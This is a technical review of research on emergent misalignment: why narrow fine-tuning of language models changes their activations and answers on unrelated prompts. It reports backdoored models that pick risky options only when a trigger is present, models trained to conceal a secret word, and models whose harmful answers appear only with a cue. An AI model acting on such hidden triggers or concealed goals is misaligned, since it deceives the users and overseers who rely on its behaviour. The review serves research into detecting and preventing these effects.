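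K(x, x′) = ⟨∇f(x), ∇f(x′)⟩

which is the kernel. For one output coordinate of a linear layer, the gradient is simply the input activation, so the kernel equals the inner product ⟨a, e⟩ from the one-layer case.

In a deep network, each weight matrix adds its own term to the kernel. At one token position, the term is the dot product of the two inputs to that matrix, multiplied by the dot product of the two gradients of the final output with respect to the matrix's output. With several tokens, the term is the sum of these products over pairs of positions. Two prompts can therefore interact through layer 40 even if their activations at layer 3 are almost orthogonal. Prompts with similar activations at a layer can still interact very little through it if their gradients there are almost orthogonal.

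Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, use this idea to follow how learning one answer changes the probability of others. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that develops the same framework, gives the effect of one step on a single prediction as

Δ log π(y | x_o) ≈ −η 𝒜(x_o) 𝒦(x_o, x_u) 𝒢(x_u, y_u)

Here x_u is the example used for the update and x_o is the one observed afterwards. The formula has three factors:

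- 𝒢 is the gap between the model's current probabilities on x_u and the target, which has a 1 for the correct token and 0 elsewhere.
- 𝒦 is the tangent kernel, now a matrix because the model has one output score per token.
- 𝒜 subtracts an average from the result, weighted by the model's current probabilities on x_o.

For example, suppose a vocabulary of three tokens has probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) on the training prompt, and the training answer is the third token. The gap is (0.7, 0.2, −0.9). If η𝒦 multiplies the gap by 0.1, the step subtracts the result from the scores on the other prompt, changing them by (−0.07, −0.02, 0.09). If the probabilities there are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the probability-weighted average of these changes is −0.023, and subtracting it gives changes in log-probability of (−0.047, 0.003, 0.113). The third token becomes more likely on a prompt outside the training data.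 Making the kernel ten times smaller would make all three changes ten times smaller.

The thesis illustrates this with handwritten digits. After one training step on an image of a 4, a network gave more probability to "4" when shown a 9, which looks similar, but its predictions for a 0 hardly changed. The kernel's size varied during training, but the ranking of which digits affected one another most stayed fairly stable for most of training.

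For language models, the formula adds up the contributions of all the tokens in the training answer. Ren and Sutherland use it to suggest why fine-tuning strengthens some hallucinations, in which a model may answer question A with phrases or facts from the answer to question B. This is a kind of transfer between prompts, although the answers need not be harmful. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a study of models that refuse harmless requests, avoids the complications of longer answers by applying the formula only to the first response token. The model predicts that token from the last prompt position, so this version of the formula is the closest to the last-token activation shift.

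The same expansion works for a vector inside the model. If h is the residual stream at the last prompt token, one step on x_u shifts it by about

δ(x_o) ≈ −η 𝒦_h(x_o, x_u) 𝒢(x_u, y_u)

where 𝒦_h has one row for each coordinate of the residual stream and one column for each vocabulary token. In the one-layer case, with fixed weights after the layer, 𝒦_h is a fixed matrix multiplied by ⟨a, e⟩, so a less similar prompt changes only the size of the result. In a deep model, the whole matrix can differ between prompts, and the same error signal can push two prompts in different directions. This offers a second explanation for why prompt overlap correlates with direction, without a separate remainder.

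### How far the approximation holds

The formula leaves out terms of order η², which can matter over a long run, according to the thesis. Adding up many steps also requires the kernel to be somewhat stable. Ren and Sutherland assume only that the relative influence of one input on others stays roughly the same, and *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) reports that they confirmed this for language models. The fine-tuning experiments in the thesis used models with up to about 3 billion parameters, less than a tenth the size of the models whose shifts Zhang and colleagues compared.

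Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, set a stricter standard called kernel behaviour. The change in the output at each step must be close to its linear approximation, and the gradients must stay close to their values before training. On 14 language tasks, they found that fine-tuning often met this standard when a meaningful prompt framed the task as filling in a missing word. These were mostly short classification tasks with limited data, so the result may not carry over to fine-tuning on thousands of long chat answers.

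Malladi and colleagues also analysed Adam, the standard optimiser for language models, which scales the step for each weight by the recent size of its gradient. Early in training, this amounts to keeping only the sign of each gradient coordinate. For one example in one linear layer, the update is then −η sign(g) sign(a)ᵀ, and the shift on a new input depends on ⟨sign(a), e⟩ instead of ⟨a, e⟩. If a = (0.9, 0.1, 0) and e = (0.1, −0.9, 0), the two are at right angles and plain gradient descent would cause no shift. But sign(a) is (1, 1, 0), and its inner product with e is −0.8, so Adam would cause a shift. Small coordinates of a count as much as large ones, so the ordinary inner product of two activations may be a poor guide to how much training on one input affects the other. Later in training, the sign rule may not hold either, and Malladi and colleagues cite concurrent work finding that no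 kernel describes Adam in general when batches are large.

*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model can keep fine-tuning in the regime where the kernel applies. It also credits Malladi and colleagues with a bound on the difference between the kernels of LoRA and full fine-tuning. The bound suggests that LoRA's compression need not greatly change which examples affect one another, but it holds only when training shows kernel behaviour.

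### When spillover is unavoidable

In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues use the tangent kernel to prove that some fine-tuning must change a model's outputs on other inputs. They define spillover as half the average squared change in the outputs on a chosen set of evaluation inputs. Whether spillover is avoidable depends on the fine-tuning tangent space, the set of weight changes formed by combining the output gradients on the fine-tuning examples.

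Some directions in that space may change the evaluation outputs a lot, and others not at all. For each direction, a weight change of length 1 produces some average squared change in the evaluation outputs. The smallest of these averages is γ², and Awasthi and colleagues call γ the tangent-space overlap. Unlike the subspace overlap of two sets of shifts, which is a score between 0 and 1, γ describes directions in weight space, depends on the direction with the least effect instead of an average over directions, and can exceed 1.

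With their output-scaling constant set to 1, the theorem is

spillover ≥ c (γ‖r₀‖ / σ)²

where c is a fixed positive constant, r₀ lists the model's errors on the fine-tuning examples before training, and σ is the most that a weight change of length 1 can move the outputs on those examples. The argument is short for a linear model. To remove errors of total length ‖r₀‖, the weights have to move by at least ‖r₀‖/σ. Gradient descent moves them within the tangent space, where every unit of movement changes the evaluation outputs by at least γ on average (in the root-mean-square sense).

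Suppose a linear model has two weights and outputs their inner product with the input. It is fine-tuned on one example, (1, 0), where its output has to rise by 2. Gradient descent therefore adds (2, 0) to the weights. If the evaluation inputs are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), both outputs rise by 1.2. Here γ is 0.6, σ is 1 and the spillover is 0.72. If the only evaluation input were (0, 1), γ would be zero and the output would not change.

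Extending this to nonlinear models requires several conditions. The loss must be the squared error, and gradient descent must fit the fine-tuning examples exactly. The gradients on those examples must be independent of one another and change slowly as the weights move. The proof also requires the initial errors to be small enough to keep the weights close to where they started, so spillover can occur even when the weights move little.

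Awasthi and colleagues tested the idea on linear models, two-layer networks and a small model with one attention layer. They pretrained each model on two groups of synthetic inputs, A and B, then fine-tuned it on a few examples from A with changed labels and measured how much its outputs on B changed (the spillover). With 32 fine-tuning examples, the linear model's average spillover rose from 0.0026 when A and B shared no input directions to 0.1555 when they shared all of them. In the attention model, it rose from 0.0062 to 0.1493. A penalty on weight movement substantially reduced that movement, but large overlap still produced large spillover.

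They also argue that distance between inputs cannot explain spillover. When they kept the mean of B the same but spread its inputs more widely, B moved further from the fine-tuning examples and the spillover grew. This rules out plain distance, but not similarity measured by inner products. When a linear layer is trained on (1, 0, 0), its output shifts four times as much for (4, 0, 0) as for the training input itself, even though (4, 0, 0) is further away. Transformers usually rescale activations before each attention or MLP layer, so differences in length probably matter less there.

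The theorem does not apply directly to emergent misalignment, because language models train on cross-entropy instead of squared error, usually with Adam. The theorem also requires the tangent space to have one independent direction for every output on every example. With 6,000 examples and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that is 300 million directions, even if only the first answer token counts. Rank-32 adapters on seven square matrices in each of 64 layers, with 4,096 rows per matrix, have only about 117 million weights, so the gradients couldn't all be independent. Even where the conditions hold, the bound weakens with more examples, because γ depends on the least effective direction in a growing space. Awasthi and colleagues call for a more detailed study of real language models.

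A positive bound would also not determine what kind of change occurs. Spillover squares the change in each output, so it does not depend on whether the evaluation outputs move in the same direction as the training outputs or the opposite one, or on whether the change is harmful.

Testing the tangent-kernel account on activation shifts takes fairly little compute. The test is to take a single very small gradient step on the whole training set, measure the resulting shifts on the evaluation prompts, and compare them with the shifts after full fine-tuning. The original model's kernel predicts the first-step shifts. If their directions and relative sizes match the final ones, similarity in the original model explains most of the pattern. If they don't, the pattern depends on changes later in training, which the original model's gradients can't predict.

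## Is the shared shift the same vector on every prompt?

The inputs to a layer tend to share a large mean, so a weight change adds a similar vector to the layer's output whatever the prompt. In the simplest account of transfer, narrow fine-tuning adds exactly the same vector to the activations on every prompt. A model trained on reckless financial advice would then be reckless about boredom and marriage too, because its activations shift in the same way on those topics as on finance.

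In experiments, narrow fine-tuning adds a constant vector to the activations, and that vector alone can reproduce much of the new behaviour. But the shifts also vary with the prompt, and some fine-tuned models misbehave only when a prompt resembles their training data.

### Splitting a shift in two

Write c for the average of the shifts δ(x) over a set of prompts, and r(x) for the remainder on prompt x:

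δ(x) = c + r(x)

The remainders average to zero, so the squared lengths add up:

average of ‖δ(x)‖² = ‖c‖² + average of ‖r(x)‖²

The constant share is ‖c‖² divided by the left-hand side. For the four shifts (4, ±3, ±1) from the earlier example, c is (4, 0, 0), so the constant share is 16/26, or 62%. When all shifts have the same length, as these do, the share equals the average cosine between the shifts on two randomly drawn prompts. Its square root, here 0.78, is the average cosine between a shift and c.

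In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) applied this split to 18 language models. They used rank-8 LoRA to adapt each one to 17 tasks with labelled answers and 9 behaviours, such as replying in a particular language. At the last prompt token, the constant part accounted for 83% of the shift's squared length on the tasks and 71% on the behaviours. With full fine-tuning it accounted for 81% on the tasks, so LoRA's low rank does not seem to explain the high share.

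These shares are high partly because each adapter's inputs came from the task it was trained on. Prompts from one benchmark have the same format and often the same ending, so a shift could be nearly constant across them but quite different on an unrelated question.

An untrained adapter with random weights also produces fairly constant shifts. The average cosine between a shift and its adapter's mean shift was 0.84 on the tasks, compared with 0.91 after training, and 0.66 on the behaviours, compared with 0.84 after training. Much of the constancy therefore comes from the model's activations rather than from what the adapter learned.

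The direction of the constant part comes from training. Gröger and colleagues separately trained a "shift adapter", which freezes all the weights and adds one learned vector per layer at every token position. On the tasks, its vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.64 with the constant parts of the trained LoRAs, but only 0.06 with the constant parts of the random LoRAs.

### The same direction on a naval battle

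A stricter test compares the shift on training text with the shift on unrelated text. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) does this with Gemma 3 12B, a Google model. The paper studies cases where a model applies what it learned in fine-tuning to very different prompts. For example, a model trained to pick the risky option in made-up scenarios, without labels identifying that option as risky, may later describe itself as a risk-taker.

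One experiment used a rank-64 LoRA adapter trained on the MLP output matrix of a single layer. It compared the vectors that the adapter added at the last 20 tokens of a training example and the last 20 tokens of a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all of the 780 cosines between pairs of these 40 vectors were close to 1 in absolute value. A rank-64 adapter can write in 64 independent directions, so the rank did not force this result.

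Strictly, this shows a constant direction, not a constant vector, because the adapter's shift could still be large on one token, close to zero on another and reversed on a third.

To test whether a fixed vector would be enough, Wang and colleagues replaced the adapter with a steering vector trained from scratch. It generalised at least as well as the LoRA adapters on every task except one involving a backdoor. They also extracted steering vectors from the trained adapters by averaging the vectors the adapters added or taking their first principal component. On a task about learning an unnamed function, these extracted vectors matched the adapter in early layers, but they were less consistent and generalised worse overall. The variation that averaging removes may be useful, or the average may be an imprecise estimate of the best vector.

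Even the trained vectors were added only at certain tokens. On the risk task, the researchers added the vector at the last token before the answer. On tasks where the model learns what a codename stands for, such as the city behind "City 12345", they added it at the codename. In those tasks, the researchers chose where to add the vector, which the adapter would otherwise have to learn.

Retraining the function vectors with different random seeds produced vectors with low cosine similarity to one another. So the added vector can be nearly the same on every prompt within one model but different in another model that learned the same thing. Low similarity between separately trained models is therefore not evidence against the constant-vector account.

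Gröger and colleagues found that a wide range of vectors can be effective. Rotating a trained shift by up to 34 degrees kept at least 90% of its effect on behaviour, and rotating it by 50 degrees kept half. Points on the straight line between vectors from two seeds were also effective, and the weakest point kept a median of 99% of the effect.

### A constant vector with a conditional effect

The backdoor task gave a stranger result. Wang and colleagues trained models to choose the risky option when a trigger appeared in the prompt and the safe one otherwise. A steering vector learned this almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind, although they added the same vector to the last token whether the trigger was present or not. (Neither the vector nor LoRA did well at the further test of getting the model to report that it had a backdoor.)

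Attention could explain this. The last token's attention to an earlier token depends on the inner product of a query, computed from the last token's activation, and a key, computed from the earlier token's activation. Adding a constant vector to the last token's activation changes its query in roughly the same way on every prompt. Suppose the change is (2, 0), an ordinary token's key is (0, 1) and the trigger's key is (3, 1). Without the usual scaling, the attention score stays the same for ordinary tokens and rises by 6 for the trigger.

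If the trigger is one of 50 tokens that previously had equal scores, its share of the attention rises from 2% to 89%. Without the trigger, nothing changes. Wang and colleagues report preliminary evidence for this mechanism. When they restored the original model's queries at the last token in every layer, the trigger stopped working.

The original model's layers can therefore turn a constant change into a prompt-dependent one. Suppose a later layer passes on only the part of a signal above 1, and fine-tuning adds 0.6 to that signal on every prompt. If the signal started at 0.8, it rises to 1.4, and the layer's output goes from 0 to 0.4. If it started at 0.1, it rises only to 0.7, and the output stays at 0.

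So whether the shift is the same vector depends on where one measures it, which may partly explain why Zhang and colleagues found less similarity at layer 64 than at layer 32.

### How far the constant part goes on its own

The constant part of the shift may be large but may not be what changes the answers. Gröger and colleagues therefore tested each trained adapter in two ways. They first kept only the constant part, by replacing what the adapter added at each adapted matrix with one fixed vector, and then ran the adapter with the constant part removed. In each case, they measured how much of the adapter's improvement over the original model remained.

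| | Constant part only | Constant part removed |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with labelled answers | 85% | 61% |
| Traits (a language, persona or format) | 88% | 33% |
| Arbitrary rules, such as a letter cipher | 74% | 26% |

On the tasks, the two percentages add up to well over 100, so either part can produce much of the improvement that the other produces. Two other ways of removing the constant part left even more of the improvement, 84% and 75%. On the traits, which are probably closer to emergent misalignment, the adapters depended much more on the constant part.

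The shift adapter got the same result without a LoRA to start from. It reached an average accuracy of 0.746 on the tasks, compared with 0.745 for a rank-8 LoRA and 0.620 for the original model.

Gröger and colleagues also switched the LoRA on for only part of the text. On six of the tasks, it kept 83% of its benefit when it was active only on the prompt and 12% when it was active only on the answer. This result supports measuring shifts on the prompt, at least for tasks like these.

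For longer reasoning, a constant vector seems to miss part of the effect of fine-tuning. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train one vector per layer on school maths problems. The vectors raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 29% to 80%, compared with 86% for training all the weights. A rank-4 LoRA, whose effect can vary with the input, reached 85%.

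The direct test for emergent misalignment is to add the mean shift from the training prompts to the original model and see how it answers. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3.5-27B in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned the model on insecure code and averaged its shifts over 6,000 coding requests. The original model gave almost no harmful answers on two benchmarks of harmful requests. With the mean shift added, it gave coherent harmful answers in all 16 categories, at a higher overall rate than the fine-tuned model.

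This shows that a constant vector taken from one narrow domain can have broad effects, but it is weaker evidence about what fine-tuning does. The researchers multiplied the mean shift by three, which moved the steered model's activations further than fine-tuning does on average. The benchmarks also measure compliance with harmful requests, not the harmful answers to innocent questions that make emergent misalignment puzzling. Cao and colleagues cite work in which random vectors weakened refusals, so a random vector of the same length would be a useful comparison.

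The Prompts used to compute the average also matter. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) examines when a model caves, meaning that it gives in to a cue in the prompt. The researchers computed the mean shift of a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice questions that contained no cue. Adding this shift to the original model at layer 12 raised the rate of caving from 0.18 to 0.87, while a random vector of similar length had no effect.

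They then took the mean shift of the same fine-tuned model on generic prompts that were not multiple-choice. Its cosine with the first vector was about 0.7, but it raised the rate only to 0.28. The part the two vectors didn't share seems to have mattered a great deal, though a difference in their lengths could account for some of the gap in their effects. So a cosine of this size between the mean shifts on training and evaluation prompts does not guarantee similar effects on behaviour.

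### The training topic shows up on ordinary web text

If fine-tuning adds the same vector on every prompt, that vector should be visible even on text unrelated to the training data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* looked for it in 33 fine-tuned models. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six were emergently misaligned, six were trained to hint at a secret word without revealing it, and one had picked up a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers.

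The researchers averaged the shifts at each of the first five tokens over 10,000 samples of web text. To interpret a mean shift, they inserted it into the model while it processed a short repetitive prompt and recorded the words it predicted. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the top words included "stocks", "investments" and "high". When they added an amplified version of that shift to the same fine-tuned model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the answer was about doubling one's returns.

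They also gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each model had been trained to do. With up to five queries to the models, it identified the broad objective for 91% of them. The best agent without the activation results did so for 39%, even with 50 queries. The relative advantage was greater for details, where the agent's answers were graded at least 4 out of 5 for 30% of the models, compared with 1% without the activation results.

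In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) reran the comparison on three emergently misaligned versions of Qwen2.5-7B. The average grade was 3.55 with the activation results and 1.80 without them.

This is strong evidence that a constant part exists, but not that it is large. Suppose c has length 1 and the remainders on different texts have length 10 and point in unrelated directions. Over 10,000 texts, the average of the remainders has a length of only about 0.1, so c stands out clearly. But c still accounts for only about 1% of the shift's squared length on any one text.

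The traces also varied with position. The researchers looked as far as the 128th token and found that later positions generally carried less information about the training topic. If fine-tuning added the same vector at every position, that vector would be as easy to read at token 100 as at token 3.

The shift cannot depend on the user's message at token positions that come before it. Chat prompts usually begin with formatting tokens and a system prompt, which is a standing instruction. Attention passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activations at these early positions are the same whatever the user writes. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that, in models trained to hide a secret word, these positions were generally the best place to recover the word.

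Fine-tuning could influence all answers through a few token positions where the shift is constant, even if the shifts on the user's own words vary. Attention can carry information from those positions to every later token.

### Why training adds a constant, and how to prevent it

*Narrow Finetuning* suggests that the constant part is a kind of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can reduce its loss by always representing baking, without learning when the topic is relevant. In the experiment described earlier, removing the constant part raised the loss on the training data in all three models. It lowered the loss on ordinary web text in every model except Gemma 3 1B, so the constant part had been making the other two slightly worse at predicting general text.

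This explanation implies that unrelated training data should shrink the constant, because always representing baking would then raise the loss on everything else. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* tested this by adding varying amounts of web text to a fixed set of 40,000 training documents. Adding one web sample for every ten documents made the traces much weaker. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2.

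However, the models also learned the false facts less well. Llama 3.2 1B lost the traces fastest and had the largest drop in learning, while the drop was much smaller in the other two models.

The same paper found little or no trace after ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects. Changing weights that all prompts share therefore does not always produce a constant shift. The shift seems to depend on the training data having something in common that the model can always represent. The standard datasets for emergent misalignment are uniform in this way, so the constant part of the shifts they produce may be unusually strong.

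### Larger shifts inside the training domain

Some evidence against a single constant vector comes from Zhang and colleagues' reconstruction of evaluation shifts. The fit kept improving as they added components, which would not happen if all the shifts were equal.

The size of the shift also depends on the prompt. Blasi Núñez and colleagues measured it in the models trained to conceal a secret word, using 20 fine-tuned versions of each of four original models. They rescaled all activations to the same length and took the squared distance between the fine-tuned and original activations. The median squared distance was about 3 to 5 times as large on prompts about the secret word as on neutral prompts, which means the activations moved about 1.6 to 2.3 times as far.

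The measure does not record direction, so the shifts on the two kinds of prompt could be parallel or quite different. A small example shows why the choice of prompts then matters so much for the constant share. Suppose fine-tuning produces these shifts:

- training prompts: (5, 1) and (5, −1)
- evaluation prompts: (1, 1) and (1, −1)

Among the training prompts, the mean shift (5, 0) accounts for 96% of the squared length, so the shift looks almost constant. Over all four prompts, the common vector (3, 0) accounts for 64%. The difference between the training and evaluation means accounts for another 29%, and variation between prompts within each set accounts for the remaining 7%. The two means point in the same direction, so their cosine is 1 even though the training mean is five times as long.

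### Misalignment that needs a cue

The constant-vector account is hardest to reconcile with models that behave well until the prompt resembles their training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, produced such models in several ways. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard test questions, such as what to do when bored on a road trip. When the question mentioned a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

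GPT-4o was also fine-tuned on insecure code mixed with harmless chat. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, it gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. With a system prompt instructing it to write its answer as a Python string, the rate was 25%, and it was still 22% when only 20% of the data was insecure code.

Training on harmless chat *after* the insecure code worked better. After 10,000 chat examples, the rate with the coding prompt was only 0.41%, but still about ten times the rate without that prompt.

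These results change the interpretation of one of the original control experiments, in which models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes had seemed well behaved. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained on this data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when they framed the test questions as teaching material. The rate for GPT-4o was only 0.3%.

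The cue can be harmless, and even far in meaning from the training data. In inoculation prompting, developers add to the training examples an instruction that explains the bad behaviour, hoping the model won't generalise it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". System prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" then elicited misaligned answers from the fine-tuned model, but not from the original.

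A constant vector that made every answer somewhat more harmful would not produce this pattern. But the backdoor experiment shows that behaviour alone can't rule out a constant vector, since attention or a threshold can make the vector's effect depend on a cue. Dubiński and colleagues measured answers, not activations, so the shift in their models could be constant or could vary by prompt.

Their results and the data-mixing test in *Narrow Finetuning* together suggest that mixing in unrelated data may remove the constant part of the shift and leave a prompt-dependent part behind. Mixing shrinks the constant part, and it also removes most misalignment on ordinary prompts while leaving it on prompts with a cue. The two papers used different models and training data, so this hypothesis still needs a direct test. If it is right, looking for shifts on web text would miss the misalignment that remains.

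### What each part would imply for transfer

The possible explanations make different predictions about the shifts and about what happens when researchers remove the constant part.

| Source of the bad answers | Shifts on unrelated prompts | Bad answers on unrelated prompts | After removing the constant part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant vector with much the same effect everywhere | Same direction and length as on training prompts | About as common as on training prompts | Disappear on all prompts |
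| A constant vector that later layers respond to only with a cue | Same where the vector enters, different in later layers | Appear only with a cue | Disappear even with a cue |
| A prompt-dependent shift | Smaller or in other directions, depending on resemblance to the training data | More common the closer the resemblance | Remain on prompts with a cue |

A fine-tuned model could combine all three. The second and third explanations are the hardest to tell apart because they predict similar answers unless someone intervenes on the activations.

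Dubiński and colleagues also produced conditional misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1, whose weights are public, so researchers could test what role the constant part of the shift plays in it. They would compute the mean shift on ordinary prompts at each layer where the adapter acts, subtract it from the fine-tuned model's activations, and ask the test questions with and without the cue. They would also need to add the same shift to the original model and repeat the questions, because subtraction alone could mislead. The prompt-dependent part may be able to produce the behaviour without the constant part, as it often did on the tasks with labelled answers.

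## Do the shared directions exist before fine-tuning, and do they cause the transfer?

The overlap between training and evaluation shifts is a correlation. Fine-tuning could shift activations on both sets of prompts in the same directions while something else causes the bad answers. To test whether a direction affects the answers, researchers add it to a model's activations or remove it, then check whether the answers change.

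A few directions have passed both tests, and one researcher found such directions in a chat model before any misaligned fine-tuning. Removing them throughout training prevented emergent misalignment, but the model also stopped giving the bad financial advice it was trained on. So it is unclear whether these directions cause bad behaviour to transfer to new prompts or are needed for bad behaviour on any prompt.

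### One direction in several fine-tuned models

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues looked for a common direction in several misaligned versions of one chat model. For each version, they computed a direction as the difference between its average activations over misaligned and aligned answers. According to Nadaf's review of their results, the directions from versions trained on different datasets had cosine similarities above 0.8 in all but four layers.

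Removing one such direction at every layer cut a model's rate of misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Removing the same direction from two models with different training data and LoRA settings eliminated 90% and 78% of their misalignment. Because the direction also worked in models it did not come from, it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. However, all the models started from the same checkpoint, and the direction came from a model that was already misaligned. These experiments don't test whether the direction already mattered in the original model, as Soligo and colleagues suggest.

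To find which parts of the model produce the shared change, Haseeb and Tahir studied attention heads, the units within each attention part that separately move information between tokens. In all three of their fine-tuned models, the activation at the last prompt token, before the model begins its answer, had moved slightly towards the misalignment direction. At layer 23, its cosine with that direction rose by 0.07 to 0.09 on average, and it rose on all ten prompts tested.

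They then copied one head's output at a time from each fine-tuned model into the original model and measured how far this moved the activation towards the misalignment direction. Three of the 368 heads were among the top five in all three models. Copying the outputs of each model's top five heads together reproduced about a fifth of the movement for the medical model and about half for the other two.

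In the reverse experiment, they gave each fine-tuned model the original model's outputs at its five top heads while it wrote its answers.

| Misaligned answers | Medical | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Five top heads restored | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Random heads in the same layers restored | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

The answers did not become less coherent. The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable between models. Heads from another model restored, on average, 59% to 119% of the effect that a model's own heads had on its preference for misaligned answers.

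These results come from only nine prompts. The random heads matched the chosen ones by layer but not by how much fine-tuning had changed their outputs, so restoring the chosen heads may simply have undone more of the training. Still, the large effects in finance and sports suggest that part of the shared shift comes from the same few components.

### Why a general change might be easier to learn

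Soligo and colleagues later argued in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026) that the general solution has a lower loss than the narrow one, according to Drake and Eberstadt's summary in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026).

A small example shows how training can favour a general change even when a narrow one fits the data equally well. Suppose the recklessness of an answer is a weighted sum of two features of the prompt. The first feature is 3 on every prompt, and the second is 1 on financial prompts and 0 elsewhere. Both weights start at zero, and the recklessness of the training answers, which are all to financial prompts, is 1.

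Gradient descent moves the weights to (0.3, 0.1). The output is then exactly 1 on financial prompts, but also 0.9 on all the others. The weights (0, 1) would fit the training data just as well without changing the output on other prompts, but they are more than three times as far from the starting point.

The general change is easy here because the model already has a strong feature that affects recklessness on every prompt. If real models lacked such a feature, fine-tuning would have to build it, and the general change might lose its advantage.

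### Finding persona directions in the untouched model

Nadaf looked for this kind of structure in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any misaligned fine-tuning. He called it a persona subspace because it represents what kind of speaker the model takes to be talking. For each user prompt, he followed three steps:

1. The model writes one answer under a neutral system prompt.
2. The model reads that answer twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious.
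3. He averages the activations over the answer's tokens in each reading and subtracts the cautious average from the reckless one.

The answer is identical in both readings, so the difference comes from what the model has read about the speaker. The difference could also reflect the wording and length of the two system prompts, which Nadaf did not match exactly. Both readings use the same model, so the difference is not an activation shift.

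He used 12 prompts in each of four domains: medicine, finance, sports and code. Across 24 layers, this gave 288 difference vectors per domain, and their top four directions formed that domain's persona subspace. The subspaces for different domains overlapped far more than random ones, though subspaces for writing style overlapped even more. For the interventions, he built a separate subspace of up to four dimensions at each of layers 18, 24 and 30.

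Nadaf's subspace existed before the harmful training, but earlier chat training could have created it. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) examined pretraining checkpoints from two open model families. Directions for four personas were already present in the earliest available checkpoints and could steer the finished chat models. The paper says pretraining continued to refine them, and Nadaf reports that the cosine between an early direction and its final version was only about 0.3. Nadaf also reports that the paper included no fine-tuning experiments, so it shows that persona directions can form early, but not that harmful fine-tuning later uses them.

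### What the first training step predicts

Nadaf also tested whether the original model's gradients predict how fine-tuning will affect its answers to unrelated questions. He paired each of 195 questions with a fixed misaligned answer and a fixed aligned answer of similar length. The margin is the log-probability of the misaligned answer minus that of the aligned one, so it rises as the model favours the misaligned answer more.

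He computed the direction of Adam's first step from 64 training examples. The inner product of that direction with the gradient of a question's margin predicts how quickly the step will move that margin. He then trained the model on insecure code and on the educational version, with three seeds each, and measured the margins at six points up to step 375.

The first-step predictions correlated with the actual changes at 0.77 to 0.80 across 75 groups of questions, so they account for about 60% of the variation in how far the margins moved. Most of the movement happened early. During training on insecure code, the average margin had risen by 37.4 nats at step 20 and by 39.5 at step 375.

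This supports the tangent-kernel idea that similarities in the original model influence where training will have an effect. However, the evidence is about the probabilities of fixed answers, and activation shifts might behave differently.

The forecast also isn't specific to bad data. The educational code raised the average margin by 35.0 nats, and the first-step prediction for one dataset worked nearly as well for the other. The forecast seems mainly to identify questions whose margins move easily under any code training. When the models wrote their own answers, the educational versions were misaligned 4.5% to 8.0% of the time and the insecure-code versions 1.8% to 5.2%. Betley and colleagues found the reverse in GPT-4o, so this model is poorly suited to studying why the educational framing helps.

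### Removing the subspace during training

For the main experiment, Nadaf fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice while removing the persona subspace from its activations. Write h for the activation and let the columns of Q be the subspace's directions, at right angles and of length 1. At the three chosen layers, the model passed on

h − QQᵀh

instead of h, at every token and throughout training. If the only direction is (0, 1, 0), the activation (2, 1, 2) becomes (2, 0, 2). The gradient cannot flow back through the missing directions either. Nadaf switched the removal off before testing, so the tests measured what the weights had learned.

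| Model | Broadly misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 27.7% |
| Persona subspace removed during training | 0.0% |
| Random subspace removed during training | 27.5% |
| A published misaligned model | 27.9% |
| Same published model, persona subspace removed when answering | 17.7% |
| Same published model, random subspace removed when answering | 28.2% |

None of the 2,100 answers in the second row was misaligned. The result also held for extreme-sports advice, where ordinary fine-tuning made 25.9% of answers misaligned. Because the persona subspace overlaps with a direction for the model's default assistant character, Nadaf removed that overlap and repeated the experiment. The misalignment rate was again 0.0%.

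Removing the subspace after training eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. Nadaf suggests that a trained model may produce bad answers partly through other directions, or that removal at answering time may be a weaker operation. In either case, the subspace seems more important for learning the behaviour than for expressing it afterwards.

Removing the subspace also lowered the model's rate of reckless answers in the training domain from 90.2% to 0.0%, although Nadaf had set a limit of five percentage points on this drop in advance. He scored answers to the training and evaluation questions on the same alignment scale, so anything that raises alignment everywhere would lower both rates. If fine-tuning never teaches the model to be reckless about money, that behavior cannot transfer to questions about boredom or marriage. The experiment therefore shows that the subspace matters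 for bad answers, but not that it has a special role in spreading them.

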